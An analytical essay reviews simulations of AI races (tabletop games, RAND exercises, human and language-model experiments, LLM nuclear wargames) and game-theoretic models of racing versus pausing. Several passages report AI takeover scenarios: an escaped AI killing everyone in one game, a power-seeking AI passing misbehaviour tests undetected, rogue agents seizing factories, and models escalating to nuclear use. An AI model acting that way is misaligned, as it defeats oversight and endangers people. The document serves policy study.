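Who played a game may also explain how it ended. The designers had already noted in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) that agreements were easier to reach when players leaned towards helping others. Such players would also be less likely to start a war or steal research, with or without a treaty. If groups of these players both signed more treaties and had better endings, the treaties might have contributed little to those endings. Timing could also mislead, because teams would have more time to negotiate in a game that was already going well.

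The facilitators also had a great deal of influence over the results. They designed the game and decided whether unusual actions succeeded and how safe AI systems were, and they did not always judge these things in the same way. Later they selected the lessons and wrote the paper. Because they had exchanged experiences throughout the four years, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be. For the 26 games without a completed form, they relied mainly on memory and any client reports, and a nuclear war is easier to remember than an uneventful pause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

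TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) reports on another game, not one of the 43, that shows how a facilitator can influence the players. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played in Paris, with Gruetzemacher as moderator. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. When human-level AI came within reach, no team spent anything on safety that turn. Gruetzemacher warned them that a catastrophe was only a matter of time and that they would have a chance if they worked together, but they kept racing. One team eventually deployed a system without being sure it was safe, and in the game's story it escaped and killed everyone.

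Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". Someone with that aim might be too ready to let a game end in disaster. But his warning in Paris pushed the players towards cooperation, so it cannot explain why they raced.

The players' own beliefs probably affected the results. People who already worried about AI would be more willing than most politicians to accept a pause, so real leaders may choose one less often than the players did. The players' worry also makes their refusal to delay a finished system more striking.

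The results about China deserve the least confidence. Most of the participants were from Europe or North America, and many were visibly less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The facilitators were not sure that the more confident performances were any more accurate. China's players usually behaved predictably and took safety seriously, at least as much as America's did. The Chinese government may behave this way, or the players may have done what Westerners worried about AI think a sensible government would do. The games therefore can't show whether China would sign a treaty in order to cheat, as Dodge and Hochberg claim. Even American participants found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one.

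The choice of teams matters too. The large companies in the game stood in for smaller ones that were leading real AI research. Microsoft, for example, was included mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. New competitors could appear as events in the story, but no players bargained for them. A treaty between four teams is easier to arrange than one that also has to bind Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and future competitors. Axios reported that later versions could include teams for companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, with Google as an extra team in larger groups.

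The older games are a partial check on how far the rules produced the results. Avin and colleagues drew on more than 30 events held before the 43, most of them with almost no fixed rules. In a small number of games with a technology tree, players often had to cooperate on safety for everyone to do well. Cooperation was easier if it began early or the players saw a common threat, such as a dangerous system close to completion. In almost all of those games, the players put everything they could into more advanced AI, even when they did not know its value and even when earlier advances had caused harm.

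The designers wrote down formal conditions for winning and losing only later, so the promise of victory cannot fully explain why players wanted to reach the next technology. They may still have wanted to because they were playing a game, since exploring a chart of future inventions is more fun than ignoring it.

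## What other exercises and experiments found

Three facilitators ran all 43 games of Intelligence Rising, so their rules and judgement could explain much of what happened. Other researchers have built simulations that work differently. In some, everyone plays an American official. In others, volunteers race in pairs for points, or language models play each other.

### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours and have two turns. Between 10 and 16 people play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, argue over what to recommend, and then learn that the crisis has changed. Because nobody plays China, the exercises can show how Americans might argue about a rival but not how the rival would respond.

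In the Two Moonshots scenario from *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), American intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks for government support. After six runs, the paper found that the players' recommendations depended heavily on two judgements.

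One was whether AGI would bring a first-mover advantage. Players who thought so wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. The other was how much AGI threatened humanity. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

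These two judgements also decide whether a race is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma or an assurance game, and the RAND players disagreed about them after hearing the same briefing. Better evidence on either question might therefore change policy even without more trust between the two countries. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI would give its owner a lasting lead. They also had to decide whether to believe the company, which had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

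Players learn at the start of the scenario that China is racing, although this is disputed in reality. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. They would probably have proposed other ideas if the scenario had begun with a Chinese offer to stop.

*Infinite Potential*, another RAND report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

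What the players wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If an AI agent had escaped, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

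A government can hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation. Uncertainty about further attacks also made the players favour more aggressive action while they still did not know who was responsible.

If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, an incident alert from Beijing could have changed the American response completely. But a Chinese government that had ordered the attack would also deny it, so Washington would need a way to check the message. Players in all four runs wanted the United States to invest in the ability to trace AI attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

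Other RAND scenarios have produced similar requests for preparation at home. The *Infinite Potential* report on the Viral Uplift scenario (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities players proposed. This gives some support to those who would rather build resilience than sign a treaty. But RAND's notetakers specifically record the capabilities and plans that players say the government needs, and they would have produced a different list if asked to record possible treaty terms.

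RAND has also used this format in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose country faced cyberattacks by criminals using a government-backed AI model. The players were closer to the real decision-makers than most people in Intelligence Rising, but they too all played members of a single government.

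These few scenarios are a small part of the hundreds of simulations that RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run. Girven, a RAND researcher, calls the simulations "a growing empirical base for understanding the human side of AGI policy". Smith and colleagues are more cautious. They changed the scenario slightly between runs, and they won't judge which policy is best until they have many more runs of the same scenario to compare.

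### When only one government wants a pause

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, runs a tabletop exercise in which players represent governments, AI companies, safety advocates and AI systems. The person playing the AI draws the AI's goals from a range that includes harmful ones. One participant has described two of these games.

In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to. China could not get a pause, and the AI systems won easily.

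The participant explained that China had little to offer a country that was ahead and did not care about the danger. The United States had more compute and more influence abroad. Even Brazil, an economic partner of China, would not support the Chinese counterproposal because it was afraid to oppose Washington. China also had little time, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence. Another participant thought China could have done better by pushing harder for an early deal.

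The deals a country will accept depend on whether it sees the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race, China has a 20% chance, and the winner takes a prize worth 100. If the United States ignores the danger, it expects 80 from racing and will refuse any deal that gives it less. If both countries see a 40% chance that the winner loses control and everyone gets nothing, racing is worth 48 to the United States and 12 to China. Both would then do better with a deal that divides the prize safely and gives the United States between 48 and 88.

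If only China sees the danger, a deal is still possible, but it must leave the United States with at least 80. The Chinese team could not offer that because its instructions were to treat American dominance as unacceptable.

These are single games, and the organisers assigned the motives that decided them. They don't show that a real American president would want a pause or that a real Chinese government would fail to get one. But comparing them does reveal a weakness in proposals that expect the weaker country to start negotiations.

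### Volunteers in a simple race

Tabletop exercises contain so much that nobody can easily tell which part made the players race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, removed almost everything except speed and risk. Two people repeatedly choose between Safe and Unsafe development, each without seeing the other's choice for that round. The rules are:

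- *Progress:* Safe moves a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half.
- *Points each round:* Two Safe players get 1 point each and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- *Length:* The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
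- *Prize:* Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points. Tied players share them.
- *Setback:* The winner, or each tied player, may then lose everything. The chance is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. The experimenters set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90%.

For a race of nine rounds, these rules give a player the following average number of points:

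| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One chooses Unsafe once, the other never does (points for the first player) | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A player can gain a lot by cheating a little. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds beats a rival who always chooses Safe by half a step, with only a 10% chance of a setback. But if both players follow this reasoning in every round, each averages 7 points instead of 59.

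Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in data from 338 people. The clearest was that players responded to each other's choices. Players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

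The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often overall, but in the detailed analysis the effect was statistically significant in one version and not in another, and it depended on the player's own last move. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

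If people mostly react to a rival's last move, telling developers that AI is dangerous may achieve less than showing them that the rival is being careful, which favours verification. But the experiment leaves out the most important feature of catastrophic AI risk, which is that a catastrophe would harm the loser too. In the experiment, a setback hurts only the player who suffers it, and the loser keeps all the points from earlier rounds. Shared harm might make both sides more careful, or it might make the trailing side more desperate to stop the leader.

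### The same race between language models

Language models are cheap players, and researchers can run the same game with them hundreds of times. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven models through the same race and compared 60 records of play from each with records from 340 of the human volunteers. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models differed greatly:

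| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it did not play like people. The researchers identified eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the humans. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of them. All of Claude Opus 5's records fitted two patterns, both of which began with a round in which both sides chose Safe. A policymaker who used one model as a substitute for the public would therefore miss most of the ways people play.

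Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. In some races with three to five players, the researchers added a sentence describing how much risk the company's executive liked to take. When GPT-5-nano was ahead, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time with the most cautious descriptions and 63% of the time with the boldest. Without a description, it took more risks when it was behind than when it was ahead, and the boldest descriptions reversed this pattern. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across the models.

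A model may also choose a move without being able to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the race only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but anyone who uses a model's choices as evidence about strategy should first check that the model can work out who is winning.

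### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the other side could not tell that this had happened.

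At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident made an already extreme action worse.

In 329 turns of play, no model used any of the eight available actions that made a concession, which ranged from giving up a minor point to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to go back to where the crisis had started. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. If governments behaved like this, threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project would be very dangerous.

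GPT-5.2 was far more violent in games with a deadline. It was usually restrained in games without one, and lost all four that it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The result still raises the question of whether players in Intelligence Rising raced partly because they knew roughly when the session would end. They often rushed to finish RTAI in the last turn. The experiment with volunteers avoided this problem by ending at random. A real AI race has no scheduled last turn, though leaders who believe a rival is months from superintelligence may act as if it did.

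Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that simulations of this kind show how language models behave, not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. A wargame is valuable because players bring professional habits, fears and loyalties, and can explain their decisions afterwards. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat a contest between models as a replacement for a wargame with human players.

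They also attribute the violence to the published writing on nuclear strategy that models learn from, most of which is about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, but express their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has established it. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own wargame between AI players, treat the cause of escalation as an open question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

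An earlier comparison with human experts supports part of the objection. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, play out a crisis between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan, then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. But the simulated team members rarely disagreed with one another, even when the researchers told them to debate. Describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. These models are now very old, and GPT-5-nano's strong response to a sentence about risk suggests that the last finding may no longer hold.

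Payne agrees that his games are about machine psychology, which is what matters when deciding whether to give AI a role in a crisis. Defence ministries are already exploring how AI could help with crisis decisions, and Plan A would eventually give aligned AI the final say over nuclear launches. A model that never makes a concession is a reason for caution about such steps, whether or not human leaders would act the same way.

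### What play can establish

*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One game is enough to show that such a misunderstanding is possible, and it gives American officials who expect their restraint to be obvious a reason to explain it through a hotline.

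Games can also reveal ways to fail that planners had overlooked. In the AI Futures Project game with the worried Chinese government, American companies tested their AI for flagrant misbehaviour. The AI wanted power but had some ethical limits, so it never misbehaved flagrantly and passed the tests. Missile strikes also destroyed many of the world's data centres. This made Taiwan more important, because each month of its chip production was now larger relative to the world's remaining stock. A treaty that called for destroying chips would also make Taiwan more important.

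Three results are more believable because they come from games with different faults. The trailing side in Intelligence Rising attacked, RAND's players recommended acceleration if they feared falling behind, and the volunteers answered Unsafe moves with Unsafe moves. Intelligence Rising gave its facilitators a lot of influence, RAND's players had no opponent, and the volunteers' experiment had no shared danger, so no single fault explains all three results. The results are not fully independent, though, because all three games began by telling people that they were in competition.

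None of these results gives the probability of a treaty or a war, because nobody picks the games at random from all the ways an AI race could go. In the AI Futures Project exercise, the outcome changed from a successful pause to an AI victory when the organisers changed which government was worried. If they ran nine games with a worried American president and one without, 90% of the games might end in a pause, but that figure would reflect only their choice of presidents. If 43 games were picked at random and none produced a lasting treaty, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 7% of such races would produce one. With six games, the limit would be about 39%.

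Simulations are better at measuring the effect of a single change. Lamparth and colleagues randomly assigned each team to face a China that wanted to escalate or one that wanted to preserve the status quo, and the experts responded differently to the two. Researchers could study a treaty in the same way, by giving half the groups strong inspections and half weak ones, then counting how many cheat. They would learn how inspections affect cheating in the simulation, but not how likely the United States and China are to accept them.

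## Whether stopping is in each country's own interest

Whether a purely self-interested country should race depends mainly on how large the risk of disaster is and how much of that risk the country can remove by stopping. Most people in simulated AI races chose to race, but that does not show that racing was in their interest.

### One race at three levels of risk

Suppose two equally strong countries each decide, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or stop. Winning the race safely is worth 100 to a country, and losing it safely is worth 20. If both stop, each gets 60. A disaster is worth −500 to both, whoever causes it. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins. (All these figures are invented.)

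In the first case, the chance of disaster is 5% if one country races and 6% if both do. A country that races alone can expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70, while the country that stopped can expect 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 500 = −6. If both race, a safe ending is worth 60 to each on average, so each can expect 0.94 × 60 − 0.06 × 500 = 26.4. In each cell below, country A's payoff comes first.

| Risk 5% or 6% | B stops | B races |
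|---|---|---|
| A stops | 60, 60 | −6, 70 |
| A races | 70, −6 | 26.4, 26.4 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 70 instead of 60 if B stops and 26.4 instead of −6 if B races. The same is true for B, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both race and get 26.4 each, though each would get 60 if both stopped.

If the risks double, to 10% and 12%, the lone racer expects 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 500 = 40, the country that stopped expects 0.90 × 20 − 0.10 × 500 = −32, and two racers each expect 0.88 × 60 − 0.12 × 500 = −7.2.

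| Risk 10% or 12% | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 60, 60 | −32, 40 |
| A races | 40, −32 | −7.2, −7.2 |

A should stop if it expects B to stop (60 against 40), and race if it expects B to race (−7.2 against −32). This is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. According to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), each side should decide whether to cooperate by comparing the average results of its two choices, weighted by the chance that the other side cooperates. Compared with racing, stopping gains A 20 if B stops and loses it 24.8 if B races, so A should stop if it is more than about 55% confident that B will stop.

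Finally, suppose the risk is 30% with one racer and 50% with two. If one country races, it expects 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 500 = −80, and the country that stopped expects 0.70 × 20 − 0.30 × 500 = −136. If both race, each expects 0.50 × 60 − 0.50 × 500 = −220.

| Risk 30% or 50% | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 60, 60 | −136, −80 |
| A races | −80, −136 | −220, −220 |

A now does better by stopping whether or not B stops, so it has reason to stop even without a treaty. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division into low, middle and high risk for two firms that can change their speed at any time.

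### The prize and the fear of losing

A country that breaks a mutual stop has an expected payoff of 100 − 600p, where p is the risk of disaster when only one country races. This is more than the 60 it gets by keeping to the stop only if p is below 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. The payoff for losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a country that races alone does not lose.

The answer depends heavily, though, on how much a state values winning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could help to enforce agreements, assumes that victory is worth at most 1.5 times as much to a state as continued cooperation, and that the risk of catastrophe without an agreement is at least 10%. It concludes that a state would need about a 75% chance of winning for defection to look rational. This is consistent with a simple calculation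 that values both defeat and catastrophe at zero, which gives 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. But the paper also says that states which valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put victory at 2 to 10 times the value of cooperation. By the same calculation, a state that put it at 3 times would need only about a 37% chance of winning.

The more a country fears losing, the more it must trust its rival before it will stop. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Suppose each country in the example considers defeat as bad as disaster, at −500. With risks of 10% and 12%, A then stops only if it is at least about 93% confident that B will too, up from 55%. With risks of 30% and 50%, A no longer stops if B races, because racing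 is worth −350 and stopping −500. An extreme fear of losing can therefore make cooperation very fragile, but the race is still not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both countries would rather stop together than race alone.

### How much danger a second racer adds

A country gains by stopping alone only if that makes a disaster less likely. Otherwise, it faces the same danger and gives up its chance of winning. In the example, if one racer creates a 30% risk, stopping alone is worthwhile only if a second racer would raise the risk above 35%.

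Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, assume that the second racer adds nothing. In their basic model, one of two identical countries is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline speed or a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either of them accelerated. Countries at the same speed have equal chances of being first, while a country that stays at the baseline against a faster rival has a smaller chance, x. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma if:

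(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 24. A shared harm below 24 gives a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a higher one gives an assurance game. But however large the harm is, holding back alone is never worthwhile, because the faster country has already imposed all of it on both. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that countries might choose differently if two countries racing were more dangerous than one.

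Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. (Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban.) In their model, the winner of the race has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it raced and no chance if it paused. A country that pauses slows down but can still win. In their main case, it has about an 18% chance of winning against an equally capable rival that keeps racing. Because that win would be safe, the pause cuts the overall risk of disaster from 15% to about 12%.

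That small reduction can make pausing alone worthwhile if a disaster is bad enough. Roussel and colleagues express the harm from a disaster as a multiple of the gain from a safe victory. In their model, for two equal countries, a mutual pause is stable if this ratio is above about 1.6, and pausing alone is worthwhile if it is above about 8.9. In the worked example, winning is 80 points better than losing and a disaster is 520 points worse, so the ratio is 6.5. This lies between the two thresholds, so their model would treat the example as an assurance game.

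The formulas also imply that the leader has less to lose from caution than its rival, contrary to the common view. If one country has a 95% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, even if a disaster is no worse than losing. The rival would race against a paused leader unless the cost of disaster were above about 3.9, because cutting safety is its only real chance to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that laggards may be less willing to take risks. In that model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader does not deploy a risky technology until it has caught up.

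Roussel and colleagues say that their result depends mainly on the harm from losing control. It also depends on their definition of a pause, which is closer to very careful development than to the halt in the MIRI draft. In their model, someone still wins the race, and the winner's system is certain to be safe if the winner paused. A country that had to give up superintelligence for decades would find the bargain less attractive.

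They also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing opinion polls, open letters and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. Much of this evidence predates the second Trump administration, which has rejected cooperation with China on AI safety. Public concern has risen, but the model depends on governments being concerned.

In the second RAND paper, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China have the more hostile option of sabotaging each other. Together they would get the highest economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. For illustration, suppose each country grows 5% if both cooperate and 2% if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur grows 6% and its victim 1%. Sabotage then adds one percentage point to a country's growth whatever the other does.

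Root finds that new "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the conflict worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. The pessimistic starting result therefore comes from a game about growth with no risk of a common disaster. That result is still a problem for supporters of deterrence by sabotage, who want a threat that neither side has to carry out.

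### How much safety racers give up

A developer can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner causes a disaster is one minus its safety level.

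A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a rival's success is as good as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. If μ is 1, so that the whole range of skill matters as much as the whole range of safety, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
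|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with five equal teams, each wins one time in five. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can lower the danger if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capabilities. The winner is then more likely to be a highly capable team that can be careful and still win.

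Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. Their firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the balance towards speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. The two racers in the example who expect −7.2 each are in a similar position.

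The effect of enmity is clearest when everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of one. With a lead of 0.3, it takes a 70% risk of disaster if the enmity is 1 and a 40% risk if the enmity is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising finding was that knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger. This finding depends on their assumption that the highest score always wins, which makes any extra speed valuable when a rival is close. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed that assumption by adding luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They call a race "decisive" if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when their decisiveness measure is 1, and an 88% chance when it is 10.

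If countries publish their capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the main case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, publishing is safer than secrecy if decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War races. In the late 1950s, secrecy led the US Air Force to believe wrongly that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, it was openness that made the Americans speed up, because they discovered that the race was close. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination of secrecy and distance,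 so these cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

If their model is right, publishing what American and Chinese systems can do, without an agreement to slow down, could make a close race worse. Proof that a rival has stopped, however, helps in an assurance game.

Their model also shows that the loser's safety matters, because if both countries run dangerous tests, each gets less protection from its own caution and so takes less care.

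The percentages in the table are not forecasts. At full enmity, both models treat losing as no better than a disaster. Few people would believe that if the disaster were human extinction. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, the worked example has an enmity of only 0.13. At that level, the risk for two teams with μ at 1 is zero if they know neither team's capability, 13% if they know both, and 41% if each knows only its own. The risk stays high in the last case because a weak team that cuts safety expects to beat only teams that are weaker and even more reckless.

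### What a government can change

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation between companies more likely, and these also apply to countries. The table applies them to the example with risks of 10% and 12%, in which each country stops only if it is at least 55% confident that the other will too. The last column shows how far this threshold falls if a government changes the relevant payoff by 20 points for both countries. The measures are examples of what a government might try with a foreign rival.

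| Condition | What it means | Possible measure | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side expects the other to cooperate | Admit inspectors | 55% |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | Share safe AI and its profits | 38% |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | Guarantee the loser's independence | 19% |
| Low advantage | Cheating a cooperative rival gains less | Threaten sanctions | 38% |
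| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worth less | Publish evidence of the danger | 19% |

A government has the most power over companies in its own country. As Askell and colleagues explain, regulation can forbid companies to neglect safety or fine them if they do, and liability law can make them pay for the harm. No authority can impose such rules on the United States or China, so each must rely on promises, penalties and inspections that the other accepts or cannot avoid. A government can also show its rival that racing is already more dangerous than the rival thinks, but it should not try to make a potential disaster worse.

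Which measures help also depends on the level of risk. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with risks of 5% and 6%, neither more trust nor lower exposure is enough, because a country that is certain its rival will stop still prefers to race. A government has to raise the payoff from cooperating or lower the payoff from cheating by more than 10 points. A change of 20 points turns the race into an assurance game, though each side must then be about 76% confident that the other will stop before it prefers to stop too.

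Sharing the prize makes stopping more attractive at both levels of risk. If the winner must give the loser 20 points, winning is worth 80 and losing is worth 40. With the lower risks, racing alone is worth only 51, and a mutual stop becomes stable. With the higher risks, the confidence each country needs that the other will stop falls from 55% to 15%. However, a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to share.

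### If one side sees a 5% risk and the other 30%

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risk, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. Real governments may disagree widely. Suppose country A believes the lower figures of 5% and 6%, while B believes 30% and 50%. A then races whatever B does, and B stops whatever A does, so A races alone. A values this outcome at 70, and B values it at −136.

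They cannot agree on a simple mutual stop, because A would get 60 from it and 70 from racing. B would gain 196 from a mutual stop by its own estimate, while A would lose only 10. B could therefore compensate A for stopping, perhaps with access to its markets or an end to export controls. Any compensation worth between 10 and 196 points would leave both better off by their own estimates. Askell and colleagues make the same general point about redistribution when one side would rather defect. B would have to provide the compensation in stages, since A would still want to race once it had received the full amount.

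B's fear weakens its bargaining position, because A knows that racing would hurt B and so has little reason to believe B's threat to race. If B believed the middle figures of 10% and 12%, it would race against A, and A's expected payoff would fall from 70 to 26.4. A would then have a much stronger reason to negotiate, although it would still be tempted to cheat. So a very worried government has a reason to hide how worried it is, and a government that expects to be paid for stopping has a reason to play down the danger. Either kind of concealment would make it harder for governments to find out what others believe.

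A moderately worried country may also become less careful when it faces a carefree one. Emery-Xu and colleagues found this in a version of their model where governments differ in how much they mind a disaster. In that version, a government that minds a great deal takes more risk against a rival that minds little than against one like itself.

Better evidence could help even if it does not bring A all the way to B's estimate of 30%. If A raised its estimate of the risk from one racer from 5% to 7%, racing alone would be worth 58 to it, and it would prefer a mutual stop. Joint research on the danger might therefore be valuable even if it changed A's beliefs only slightly.

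A and B could also agree that A may continue alone but must stop if a joint safety test finds that its system would cause a disaster. Assume that the test catches half of all such systems and never raises a false alarm. A thinks it has a 95% chance of winning safely, a 2.5% chance of being stopped by the test and a 2.5% chance of causing a disaster, so the agreement has an expected value of 84 for A. B puts these chances at 70%, 15% and 15%, which gives the agreement an expected value of −52 for B. Both prefer this to letting A race without a test. A expects to pass, and B thinks the test has a substantial chance of preventing a disaster.

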